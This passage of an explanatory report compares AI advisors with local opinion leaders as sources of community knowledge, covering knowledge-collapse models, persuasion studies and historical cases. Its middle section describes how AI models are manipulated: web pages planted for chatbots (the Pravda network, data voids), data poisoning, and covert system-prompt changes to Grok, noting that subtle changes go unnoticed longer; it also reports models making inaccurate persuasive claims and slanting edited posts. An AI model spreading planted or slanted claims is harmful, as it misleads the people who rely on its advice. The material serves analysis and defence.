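Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut back on learning. If a 1 percent fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by less than 4 percent, more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge but never eliminates it at any finite accuracy. If effort falls by more than 4 percent, a community that starts below a tipping point loses all its general knowledge. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community collapses, wherever it starts. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate how strongly people respond. A response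 of more than four to one seems very large for a field like medicine, where, the paper notes, compulsory training keeps learning from falling very far.

The evidence that people are contributing less is suggestive at best. It includes falling activity on Stack Overflow and on Wikipedia pages that ChatGPT can replace, but the Reddit comparison showed no similar fall in advice groups.

Two assumptions make the model too pessimistic. The first is that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge, but a mother can benefit from good advice to wait until her daughter's asthma is under control without understanding why it is good. The second, made only in the main version, is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although people often ask chatbots how vaccines work. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar relax the second assumption in two extensions. In one, AI also helps people pool what they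 know, but general knowledge still dwindles as AI becomes very accurate unless the pooling improves fast enough. In the other, AI makes discoveries of its own, and general knowledge never falls to zero. The researchers expect such discoveries mainly where a machine can check the answer, as in formal proofs. AI is already proving important new theorems, so in mathematics the second extension is more realistic than the main model. It is less clear that AI could discover by itself how a vaccine is working out in one town.

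A third assumption, which errs the other way, is that the AI's personal advice stays just as accurate after human knowledge has vanished, even though the paper says that AI needs human knowledge to learn from. If the advice got worse too, people would lose the one benefit they had received in exchange for that knowledge. They might also start learning for themselves again, which could stop the spiral.

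In the model, moderately accurate AI raises long-run welfare and very accurate AI lowers it, so there is a best level of accuracy, which the MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls a "sweet spot". If knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point, the model's best policy starts with a temporary moratorium on personalised AI advice so that people can rebuild that knowledge. A regulator then permanently caps the AI's accuracy by adding noise to its recommendations.

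The moratorium appears harmless only because the model averages welfare over an endless future, so a few bad years don't affect the result. Patients would still get worse advice during those years. Setting the cap is also risky. In very large communities where collapse is possible, the best accuracy is at least 80 percent of the accuracy at which every community collapses. Nobody knows where that threshold is, and a regulator who set the cap a quarter too high would make every community collapse.

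A less drastic remedy is to help people share what they learn. In the model, this always raises welfare, and it raises the level of AI accuracy that a community can tolerate. The MIT Stone Center gives public forums and professional networks as examples. A nurse who hears how forty children did after the vaccine and tells the next mother does the same on a small scale. If mothers stop consulting her, they may learn less themselves, and what they do learn may no longer reach anyone else. An AI could do this instead if it collected mothers' experiences as well as answering their questions, but the chatbot in Rajasthan rarely got supervisors to share what they knew.

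## How AI advisors and local leaders can be manipulated

Now suppose a company wants to mislead the town. It would sell more of its asthma remedy if mothers believed that the new vaccine was dangerous for children with asthma. It could try to get either the nurse or the mothers' AI advisor to tell them so. Its choice depends on whether it can reach each of them, what that would cost, how many people one success would affect, and how likely someone is to notice.

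### Leaving false pages for an AI to find

Many AI advisors search the web before they answer, so anyone who can publish a web page might influence them. The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, well over a hundred websites that publish pro-Kremlin articles in many languages. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concludes that it was aiming at chatbots more than at human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. When they tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network, 33 percent of the answers repeated them.

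A later test found that chatbots supported false claims much less often. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to four popular chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers, but only four of those used the link to support a falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for keeping its full set of questions private, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

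Neither figure measures how often ordinary users run into Russian propaganda, because both teams started from claims they already knew to be false. The same is true of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), in which 11 chatbots repeated false news claims more than 28 percent of the time. Those claims were circulating widely online, so the result doesn't show how much effect planting them had. Alyukov and colleagues' lower estimate seems the better guide to the Pravda network's influence on well-covered subjects, because they published their method.

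Nearly all of the 34 citations came in answer to narrow questions that closely matched a Pravda story on an obscure subject, such as biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered. They see little sign of successful manipulation, but they accept that somebody can create a data void on purpose. A manipulator would also look for existing ones. Euronews (2025) reports that six of ten chatbots repeated as fact a claim that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, and that several linked to Pravda sites. The claim came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio of his voice.

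Many of the questions people bring to a local opinion leader fall into data voids. No newspaper has checked whether a particular clinic keeps its vaccines cold enough, so a few false pages about it might be all an AI could find. The remedy company would have a harder time getting an AI to repeat the general claim that the vaccine harms children with asthma, because health agencies and medical journals have written a lot about asthma and vaccines.

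Planted opinions can work as well as planted facts, and a few may be enough. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, asked three models whether voters should recall each of 32 Taiwanese officials. All the models received the same background material, and in some runs they also saw ten real social media comments, mostly in favour of recall. The comments moved the models' average verdict toward recall by 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1, almost enough to cancel their initial lean against it. Fifty or a hundred comments had no greater effect than ten, but ten with a more extreme tone had roughly twice the effect. Comments against recall had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

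People reading the models' explanations would have had trouble spotting the comments' influence. Only about 5 percent of the explanations repeated a claim from the comments. The rest just became more negative in tone, even though the verdicts had shifted.

A manipulator can also slip misleading material into the text a company uses to train a model. This is called data poisoning, and it leaves the error in the model itself.

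### Changing the instructions

The owner of an AI can steer it much more easily, by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that commercial AI advisors work under and users don't normally see. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that somebody, whom it did not name, had changed Grok's instructions early that morning without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In February the company had blamed an employee for another unapproved change, an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

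If xAI's account is right, one person with access could change what a widely used AI told people, with little effort, and this happened twice in four months. X users noticed the May change within hours, mainly because Grok brought up South Africa when people hadn't asked about it. If it had done so only when they asked about South Africa, the change might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

After the May incident, xAI promised to review changes to Grok's instructions, monitor its answers around the clock and publish the instructions. Outsiders have already used the published instructions to find a subtler slant. X has a button that asks Grok to explain a post. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, reproduced this feature and had Grok explain 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, in three statements each. For the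 posts in favour, 35 percent of the statements supported the post's position and 10 percent opposed it. For the posts against, more than half supported it and 4 percent opposed it. After allowing for differences between posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimate that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a post against abortion rights than one in favour (95 percent interval 9 to 38).

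They then removed the four main guidelines in the instructions one at a time. The slant came largely from a guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects). Without it, neither of their two measures of bias was distinguishable from zero. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and the audit doesn't show that xAI wanted this result. But a company that did want it could write an equally bland guideline. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law would probably permit this, and that it is unclear whether companies must test for such biases or disclose them.

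The audit covers one subject and 78 posts, and another AI model classified Grok's statements, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But comparing the same posts with and without one guideline is a good way to find the cause, and outsiders could not have done it without the published text.

### Paying a person

In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that hired popular political commentators to make videos. Journalists soon identified the company as Tenet Media. According to the indictment, its founders knew the money was Russian, but the commentators were told it came from a wealthy European investor, who did not exist. One commentator's contract was worth $400,000 a month. Several commentators later said they had been deceived and that nobody had told them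 what to say.

The indictment is only an accusation, but the method it describes is instructive because it doesn't require anyone to lie on camera. A buyer can look for people who already hold a convenient opinion and pay for them to express it more often. The remedy company could do the same with a nurse who sincerely doubts the new vaccine, perhaps by sponsoring a series of talks. Even friends who know her well would see no change in her, because she would still be saying what she believes.

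The commentators had national audiences, so they were influencers rather than local opinion leaders. They were also expensive. According to the indictment, Tenet's videos got more than 16 million views on YouTube, so each view cost roughly 60 cents, though people may also have watched the videos elsewhere.

Each local leader should cost far less to manipulate than an AI advisor. In the Haryana trial, recruiting six talkative people per village and reminding them twice a month raised vaccinations. The same method could be used to spread a false message. A leader who spread one would risk her standing once people found out, but it could take years for them to discover that a claim about rare side effects was false.

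The difficulty is doing this in many places without anyone talking. Suppose each leader the company approaches has a 1 percent chance of reporting it to a newspaper. If it approaches the 25 leaders of one town, the chance that none of them does is

$$0.99^{25} \approx 78\%$$

If the company approaches 1,000 leaders in 40 towns, the chance that the scheme stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. This overstates the risk of exposure, because the leaders may not decide independently and the company could approach them through different front organisations. Even so, secrecy becomes much harder to keep with every additional town, a problem an AI's owner doesn't face.

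Someone who wants to influence what the nurse says can also pressure her instead of paying her. The clinic that employs her could tell her not to discuss side effects, or a pastor could make it uncomfortable for her to recommend the vaccine. Pressure costs little, but only people with some power over her can apply it, and the congregation often knows who they are.

### Four differences between the targets

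| Method | Who can use it | Cost | People one success affects | Chance that somebody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an AI's instructions | Its owner, or an employee with access | Almost nothing | All its users | High if clumsy, low if slight |
| Planting web content | Anyone who can publish | Low for an obscure subject, high for a well-covered one | Users who ask about that subject | Moderate if the AI cites the page, otherwise low |
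| Paying a local leader | Anyone with money and an introduction | Moderate for one, high for many | Her followers, perhaps forty families | Low for one leader, high for many |
| Pressing a local leader | Her employer, an official or a respected elder | Low | Her followers | Moderate, since people know who has a hold over her |

The entries for leaders are mostly judgement, because nobody has measured how often such attempts succeed or come to light.

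How long a manipulation lasts can matter as much as how many people consult the AI or local leader being manipulated. Suppose an AI has a million users, and one in a thousand asks about a vaccine each day. A crude change that is caught after half a day misleads at most 500 people, which is close to the number of families a dozen dishonest nurses would reach if each served forty. A slight change that goes unnoticed for a year can mislead 365,000. Someone who controls an AI therefore has good reason to make subtle changes, though these may persuade fewer of the people who see them.

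### How far a steered AI moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of this subject. Tens of thousands of British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models, which argued for set positions on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after. In an average version of the experiment, a conversation of about nine minutes moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. The team retested the effect of one model a month later and found that 36 to 42 percent of it remained.

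A conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message by the same model. Packing the conversation with factual claims made it more persuasive, but tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. The most persuasive combination of methods would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5. About 30 percent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

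Manipulators also don't need the largest models. Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small model that anyone can download with a second model that picked the most persuasive of 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model of the time.

Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. In the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The effects were larger in the other two countries. According to Nature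 Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates in all three countries, although they were told to stick to facts.

These experiments are in a way too favourable to the persuader, because the participants were volunteers and, in Lin's experiments, knew that the AI would try to change their minds. Walter Quattrociocchi, a researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025), thinks the results are more likely to be underestimates, because in ordinary life people use AI continually and may be less on their guard. Both points are reasonable, and we can't tell from these experiments which matters more.

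*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In the first two of the four studies, no individual person did better than the AI's average. In another part of the work, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

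The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People speak much faster than they type, so a nurse talking in a church hall would be at less of a disadvantage than the debaters were.

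The nurse also has the mother's trust, while the debaters in the experiment had never met the people they were trying to persuade. The results are good evidence that AI can be more persuasive than a skilled stranger in a typed conversation, but they don't show whether it could talk the mother out of advice from someone she has trusted for ten years. A steered AI may not need to do that if the mother no longer asks the nurse.

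### What it costs to change a vote

A campaign that wants to use its own chatbot first has to get people to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to include this in the cost. They found that one conversation with a chatbot and one campaign video were about equally persuasive, each raising support for an immigration policy by about 13 points at first and about 5 points a month or so later. They then divided the cost of reaching somebody by the chance of persuading them:

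$$\text{cost per voter} = \frac{\text{cost per person reached}}{\text{share of those people persuaded}}$$

Recruiting people through ads on platforms owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company, cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the model. If one in twenty people changes their mind, that is about $74 per voter persuaded. Recruiting from a paid survey panel was cheaper, at $48. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the version published in 2026 gives a range of $48 to $75, compared with $100 for ordinary video ads.

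The $100 depends almost entirely on one assumption. A video advertisement costs about 5 cents per viewer in an election year. Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements keep only 1 percent of their survey effect in real life, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. That leaves a lasting effect of 0.05 points, or one viewer in 2,000, and

$$\frac{\$0.05}{0.0005} = \$100$$

The researchers had asked 12 experts about this, and the lowest answer was 1 percent. The median answer, 14 percent, would lower the cost to about $7. The researchers also assumed that the chatbot keeps its full survey effect, although they noticed that people who came from Meta chatted differently from the paid participants. At the experts' median, chatbots would cost roughly seven to ten times as much as advertisements. So the study gives little reason to think that AI is cheaper for a campaign that has to find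 its own audience.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four newer models, from 2025, on the same immigration policy and found that they raised support by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If that advantage lasts as long as the original effect did, it cuts the chatbot's cost by a third, to between $32 and $50, which is still well above $7.

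Reaching many people is the larger obstacle. When the team offered Meta users a dollar to talk to the chatbot, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. Most people apparently don't want to discuss immigration with a campaign's chatbot, even for money.

All of these costs fall on someone who has to bring people to a new chatbot. If people already consult an AI advisor, its owner or an employee who changes its instructions can reach them without paying for their attention. So can a manipulator who plants a page that the AI happens to find. The low uptake in the Meta trial is therefore reassuring about campaign chatbots, but it is little evidence about the advisor on the mother's phone.

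### An unseen neighbour

An AI can influence people who never consult it if others use it to write. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to write social media posts based on short texts by people on 13 contested subjects, and told the models to keep each author's voice and meaning. The researchers used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models still shifted the opinions, and models from different companies mostly shifted them in the same direction, for example towards gun control.

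Asking a model for its opinion does not reliably reveal this slant. The models' answers tended to favour atheism but their edits pushed posts against it, so an auditor who only asked direct questions would have predicted the wrong direction.

To see what such edits could do to a community, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. It resembles DeGroot's, except that people never entirely let go of their first opinion. In each round, person $i$'s opinion becomes

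$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\sum_j W_{ij}\, y_j(t)$$

Here $\lambda$ is her stubbornness, the weight she always gives to her original opinion, and $W_{ij}$ is the share of her attention to others that goes to person $j$. She doesn't see $j$'s real opinion $x_j$, only the edited version

$$y_j(t) = m\, x_j(t) + (1-m)\,\nu$$

The number $m$ is how much of the author's opinion remains after editing. The AI leaves an opinion at the neutral point $\nu$ unchanged and pulls all others towards $\nu$.

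Substituting the second equation into the first shows that everyone gives weight $(1-\lambda)(1-m)$ to the fixed opinion $\nu$. It is as if everyone had the same extra, invisible neighbour who never changes her mind.

Take a town where everybody starts at 0.5 on whether to vaccinate, with a stubbornness of 0.2. The AI keeps 90 percent of each author's opinion ($m = 0.9$) and has a neutral point of 0.8. The first edited messages then express an opinion of

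$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.53$$

which is a shift of 0.03, probably too small for an author to object to. After reading these messages, people move to $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.53 = 0.524$. Their next messages start from 0.524, and the AI pushes those up as well. Opinions stop moving when

$$x = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8\,(0.9x + 0.08)$$

which gives $x \approx 0.586$. The town has moved by 0.086, nearly three times the shift in a single message, although the unseen neighbour gets only 8 percent of anyone's attention.

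For a town like this one, Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the final shift equals the shift in the first messages multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

This factor is more than 1 only if people are fairly open to influence. With a stubbornness of 0.5 instead of 0.2, it is about 0.91, and the town moves by 0.027, slightly less than a single message does.

The AI also shifts the beliefs of people who avoid it. If half the town uses it and everyone reads users and non-users equally, the final shift is 0.05 for both groups. Halving AI use removes only about two fifths of the AI's effect.

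A local opinion leader can make more difference. Suppose the nurse holds firmly to 0.5 and writes her own messages, and everyone gives her 30 percent of the attention they give to others. Under the same formulas, the town then shifts by 0.034 instead of 0.086. If she keeps her opinion but lets the AI polish her messages, the shift is 0.048, because she passes on some of the slant without believing it herself.

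Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, some of whom used an AI whose edits followed the measured biases. In some cases the average opinion moved 8.9 times as far as the AI's first edits would suggest. The links between users were real, but their opinions and stubbornness were invented, so the result only shows what could happen. The simulated users also never learn to expect the AI's slant. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seemed to allow for a chatbot's flattery, and readers who know that AI polishes most posts might allow for its slant too, if they could tell which way it leans.

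### How each side can defend itself

A central target has the advantage that its owner can monitor and repair it. Once xAI corrected Grok's instructions, the correction applied to everyone, whereas nobody could correct a thousand bribed nurses in a day. A company can also keep known propaganda out of its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded sites blacklisted as disinformation sources, including the Pravda network.

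But the owner has to keep up with attackers. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then began drawing on the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. Mistral's chatbot had not improved and still repeated false claims 37 percent of the time. Blocking a site also fails if somebody else copies from it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites, and few developers would want to leave out Wikipedia.

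Central repair doesn't help when the AI's owner is the manipulator, because the owner decides what counts as a fault. Protection then has to come from outside auditors who can read the AI's instructions, or from competing companies whose models have different slants. For example, Grok's explanations leaned against abortion, while one of Google's models leaned in favour of it when editing posts, so a user who compared the two might notice a slant. Comparison would not reveal a slant shared by all the companies' models, and on many subjects they did all lean the same way.

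The number and variety of local leaders help protect a town from manipulation. The remedy company can win over one nurse, but the town has 24 other leaders with different employers, friends and opinions. The company would have to win over 13 to control what most of them say. This gives less protection to a mother who only ever asks the nurse. She has to rely on what she knows about the nurse, such as who pays her and whether she has started recommending a particular remedy to everyone. People probably notice a sudden change in a friend but often miss a sponsor who pays her to keep saying what she already believed. Trusting her can also make them less likely to check.

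An adviser who looks at the evidence for herself can also weaken a manipulation that has already reached the AI. Hsu and colleagues found a similar effect, though in AI models rather than nurses. One model read the ten comments and passed its verdict and reasons to a second, which passed its own to a third. The later models had the background material but not the comments. By the third model, the shift had fallen from 0.17 to 0.08, nearly half its original size, because each later model partly returned to the conclusion it had reached from the evidence alone. The reasons seem to account for most of the shift that remained, since models passed on very little of it when they gave only their verdict and confidence.

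That gives some support to Katz's view of the leader as a critic who filters media claims. A nurse who has seen forty vaccinated children with asthma has her own evidence, which the remedy company did not plant, and she can check the AI's answers against it. If she and the other 24 leaders only repeat those answers, the company needs to mislead only one model rather than win over 13 people. People will then hear its claim from 25 neighbours they trust, none of whom has been paid.

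## How communities notice and correct mistaken beliefs

Suppose most people in a town falsely believe that a new vaccine is dangerous for children with asthma. To correct the mistake, someone has to notice that the belief doesn't match what happens to vaccinated children with asthma, and she has to say so. People then have to believe her, and the correction has to reach those who heard the original claim.

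The nurse is well placed to notice common problems. Suppose an AI advisor tells everyone that the vaccine gives one child in 1,000 a bad rash, when the true figure is one in 20. A mother whose only child gets a rash may put it down to bad luck. The nurse hears how 40 children did, so she has a 60 percent chance of hearing about at least two rashes. If the AI were right, that chance would be less than one in 1,000. But if the vaccine causes something serious in one child in 10,000, the nurse will probably never see a case. Finding it takes someone who can pool reports from many families. An AI company might be able to do this, since mothers ask chatbots about rashes, although they ask mainly when something has gone wrong.

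A town with many leaders also has many chances to catch a mistake. If each of the 25 leaders has a one in ten chance of noticing the error, speaking up and convincing people, and they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%$$

If they come to trust the AI over what they see, and each one's chance falls to one in a hundred, the town's chance falls to 22 percent.

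### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The classic case of local people finding mistakes in expert advice comes from Cumbria, in northern England. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident on the Cumbrian hills. Scientists first said it would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the sale of sheep from the area. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still restricted when the sociologist Brian Wynne described the affair in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), using long interviews with the farmers.

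The scientists had relied on studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays available to roots. The grass took it up, the sheep ate the grass, and the contamination kept returning.

Scientists, not the farmers, uncovered this error over the next two years as they tried to explain why the readings stayed high. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the problem at the time and that the government had ignored their warnings.

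The farmers did catch the experts' mistakes about sheep. To test whether the mineral bentonite would bind the caesium, scientists spread it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in on them. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. The farmers knew there was very little of it, and one said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". An official also mentioned straw as feed, which astonished farmers who had never seen a sheep show any interest in it.

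The farmers noticed the mistakes and spoke up, but the scientists did not believe them. Wynne says this was partly because the farmers had learned what they knew by word of mouth and apprenticeship, and nobody had written it down in a way that scientists would recognise as evidence.

Many of the farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex that had a serious fire in 1957. They mostly kept quiet about this and refused to tell journalists, because they had relatives and neighbours who worked there. Scientists insisted that the caesium came from Chernobyl, but officials later admitted that only about half of it did. The rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Farmers who thought that none of it came from Chernobyl were wrong too. Because the farmers kept their doubts private, it was harder for anyone to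 work out which ones were sound.

Wynne's evidence is weakened by his reliance on interviews after the event, since farmers probably remember their correct predictions better than their wrong ones. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of a book that seems to take his study as its model, called the results of such interviews "hardly surprising". The failed bentonite trial is harder to dismiss, because the scientists abandoned it.

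An AI advisor might have helped with the question of soil. If the ecologists had published what they knew about peat, a farmer could have asked whether the forecast applied to his land and got a better answer than the ministry's. The advisor would probably have been useless on the fences, since only the farmers had the relevant knowledge. It could also have made the silence about Sellafield worse. A farmer who won't voice a suspicion in front of his neighbours may be willing to discuss it with a chatbot. If 150 farmers do that separately, each may feel heard, but none learns that the others share his doubts.

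### When nobody tests the rejected idea

A community can also miss a mistake because everyone has stopped trying the alternative. The lecture *Communication and Diversity* (2014) recounts that in 1954 a researcher, Palmer, looked for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,000 patients and found none. His method could not detect the kind that causes ulcers. Almost all doctors dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it stayed unpopular until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in about 1983, for which they later won a Nobel Prize.

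The philosopher Kevin Zollman has argued that doctors might have found the truth sooner if Palmer's result had spread more slowly. His paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) illustrates the general problem with an example of four medical researchers, an old treatment and a new one. The researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the two with estimates above 0.5 test the new one. Work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one.

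Suppose the new treatment is in fact better. A trial of it gives a good result with probability 0.6, whereas a worse treatment would give one with probability 0.4. There is a 16 percent chance that Carol and Dina both get bad results in the first round. If all four researchers hear both results, Bayes's rule multiplies everyone's odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = \frac{4}{9}$$

Even Dina's confidence in the treatment falls from 0.66 to 0.46. Nobody tests the treatment again, so nobody finds out that the two results were bad luck. If Dina had known only about her own result, her confidence would have fallen to 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

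Zollman's example stops after one round, but it is easy to work out the long run. The chance that a series of trials of the better treatment will ever contain $k$ more bad results than good ones is $(2/3)^k$. If the four researchers share everything, they all give up once their bad results outnumber the good by two, which happens 4/9 of the time, or 44 percent. If Carol and Dina never compare results, Carol gives up as soon as she is one bad result behind and Dina when she is two behind. The chance that both give up is then only

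$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{4}{9} \approx 30\%$$

The price is that Ann and Beth, who hear from nobody, never learn about the better treatment.

Zollman simulated groups of up to about a dozen people, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement of who sees whose results. People in a ring, who see only the results of the person on either side, settled on the better option most often. Adding one central person whom everybody can see made the group less reliable, and letting everybody see everybody was worst. The more reliable arrangements were also slower. When each person sees only a few others' results, a run of bad luck with the better option discourages only a few people and the others continue testing it, but good results also spread slowly.

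A town where everyone reports their results to one AI and follows its advice is much like a town where everyone sees everyone else's results. If the AI stops recommending a kind of maize after one bad season, all 100 farmers may drop it and never learn that the season was unusual.

### How often the effect appears

The main objection is that sparse networks help only when the problem is very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the worse option succeeded 50 percent of the time and the better one 50.1 percent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the simulations with other numbers. For ten people who each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring network's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared when that rate was 52.5 percent.

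The ring's accuracy advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 people and the original success rates, the ring always found the better option and the fully connected group found it 99.1 percent of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group. The ring's accuracy advantage grew when people had less data in each round, because small samples are more often misleading.

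More communication helps under some other changes to the model. Rosenstock and colleagues cite work by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which people sometimes try an option they think is worse. If people do this often enough, the connected group does better. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite Holman and Bruner, who found that connected groups do better when some members try to mislead the rest, as the remedy company would.

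In his review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman accepts that variety has little value on easy problems, but cites several laboratory experiments in which limiting how much people saw of each other's work sometimes helped groups solve hard ones. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports the same for groups of AI models, which do best when they are connected but not too densely.

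Zollman's result is therefore a poor argument for keeping people away from AI in general, because some questions are easy, such as whether a vaccine often causes fever, and it is better for their answers to spread quickly. The argument is stronger when the options are nearly equal and evidence comes in slowly, as with two kinds of maize that do well in different years.

Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better to have some people keep exploring, or to demand more data before anybody gives up, than to cut communication. An AI advisor could organise the exploring better than neighbours can, for instance by suggesting that five of the 100 farmers keep a small plot of the rejected maize. It would have to tell them why, because they would be risking a worse harvest for everybody else's benefit. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*,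 warn that mechanisms that preserve variety can also stop a community from agreeing promptly on a theory that works.

### Leaders who defend a mistake

Local leaders can also help a false belief persist. In 2003, political and religious leaders in Kano and other states of northern Nigeria told parents to refuse the polio vaccine, saying it might contain HIV or drugs that cause infertility. In *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (2007), Ayodele Jegede traces some of the distrust to 1996, when Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children in Kano during a meningitis epidemic. Families later said they had not given proper consent.

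Kano's boycott of the polio vaccine lasted about a year, and polio spread from northern Nigeria to countries that had been free of it. Assurances from the World Health Organization did not end the boycott. Kano resumed vaccination in 2004, using vaccine from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country that Kano's leaders were willing to trust. Political pressure also played a part, so it is unclear from this case how much the new source mattered by itself.

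These leaders had the same advantages as the nurse. People knew them, shared their religion and had good reason to think they cared about local children. Their suspicion was understandable, given what happened in 1996. But each parent who refused made refusal look more normal to the next, and a leader who changed his mind would have had to admit that he had put children at risk.

Parents with an AI advisor could have checked the claim about infertility privately, without defying anyone. Some would probably have vaccinated their children as a result. Others, who thought the vaccine was a Western plot, would have had little reason to trust a Western company's AI.

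### Who is believed

A correction can fail because of who delivers it, so choosing a better messenger should help. Marcella Alsan and Sarah Eichmeyer tested this in *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand* (2024). They showed messages about flu vaccination to Black and White American men without a college education, and varied whether the speaker was a medical expert or a layperson of the viewer's own race. The laypeople were more effective, especially with the men least willing to get vaccinated.

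This fits Rogers's view that people want to hear from somebody like themselves. It seems to conflict with the trial in Haryana, where messengers chosen because villagers trusted them did no better than random ones. But many parents in Haryana may only have needed to hear about a vaccination session, whereas the effects in the American experiment were largest among reluctant people. Trust could well matter more when people are reluctant. The laypeople in the American experiment were also strangers on a video, so it shows the value of similarity but provides little evidence about whether knowing the messenger matters.

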